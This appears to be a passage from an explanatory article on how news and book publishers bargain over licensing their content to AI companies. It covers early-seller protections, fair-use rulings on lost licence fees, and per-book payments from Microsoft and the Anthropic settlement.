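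Competition between AI companies probably helped the *Times*, which could sell to Amazon no matter how many publishers OpenAI had already signed. Current news is also harder to replace than an archive, because answering questions about today's events requires today's reporting. Smaller publishers with neither advantage have had far fewer offers, so the published deals are better than what a typical holdout could expect.

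Early sellers can protect themselves too. The Associated Press reportedly obtained the right to reset its terms if OpenAI gave another publisher a better deal. Such a clause reduces the risk of selling first. It also makes OpenAI more reluctant to pay later publishers well, because it would then have to pay the Associated Press more too. If faction A gave the smaller chip firm such a clause, the other holders might find faction A a tougher bargainer.

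In American courts, early deals may have helped the publishers that sued. Courts deciding whether copying is fair use consider its effect on the market for the original. In 1994, an appeals court ruled in a case against the oil company Texaco that lost licence fees could count where a workable licensing market existed. Every licence that OpenAI signs makes it harder to argue that no such market exists for AI. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a May 2025 report on AI training. But in June 2025, Alsup and another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, refused to count lost fees for licensing books as training material. Chhabria reasoned that the argument was circular because it assumed that AI companies needed permission, which was the question the court had to decide.

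Holding out has not clearly paid authors and publishers more for their books than selling. An author and publisher who accepted Microsoft's offer shared $5,000 per book for a three-year license, while those in the Anthropic settlement could expect about $3,000 per book before legal fees. The settlement released only claims over past copying, so owners can still license the same books to Anthropic or its rivals. Microsoft also chose which books it wanted, and might never have made an offer for most of the 480,000 books in the settlement.

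Publishers can also correct a bad deal more easily than a chip firm could. OpenAI's licence from News Corp lasts until 2029. The two sides can then bargain again over new articles, though OpenAI's models may keep what they learned from the old ones.
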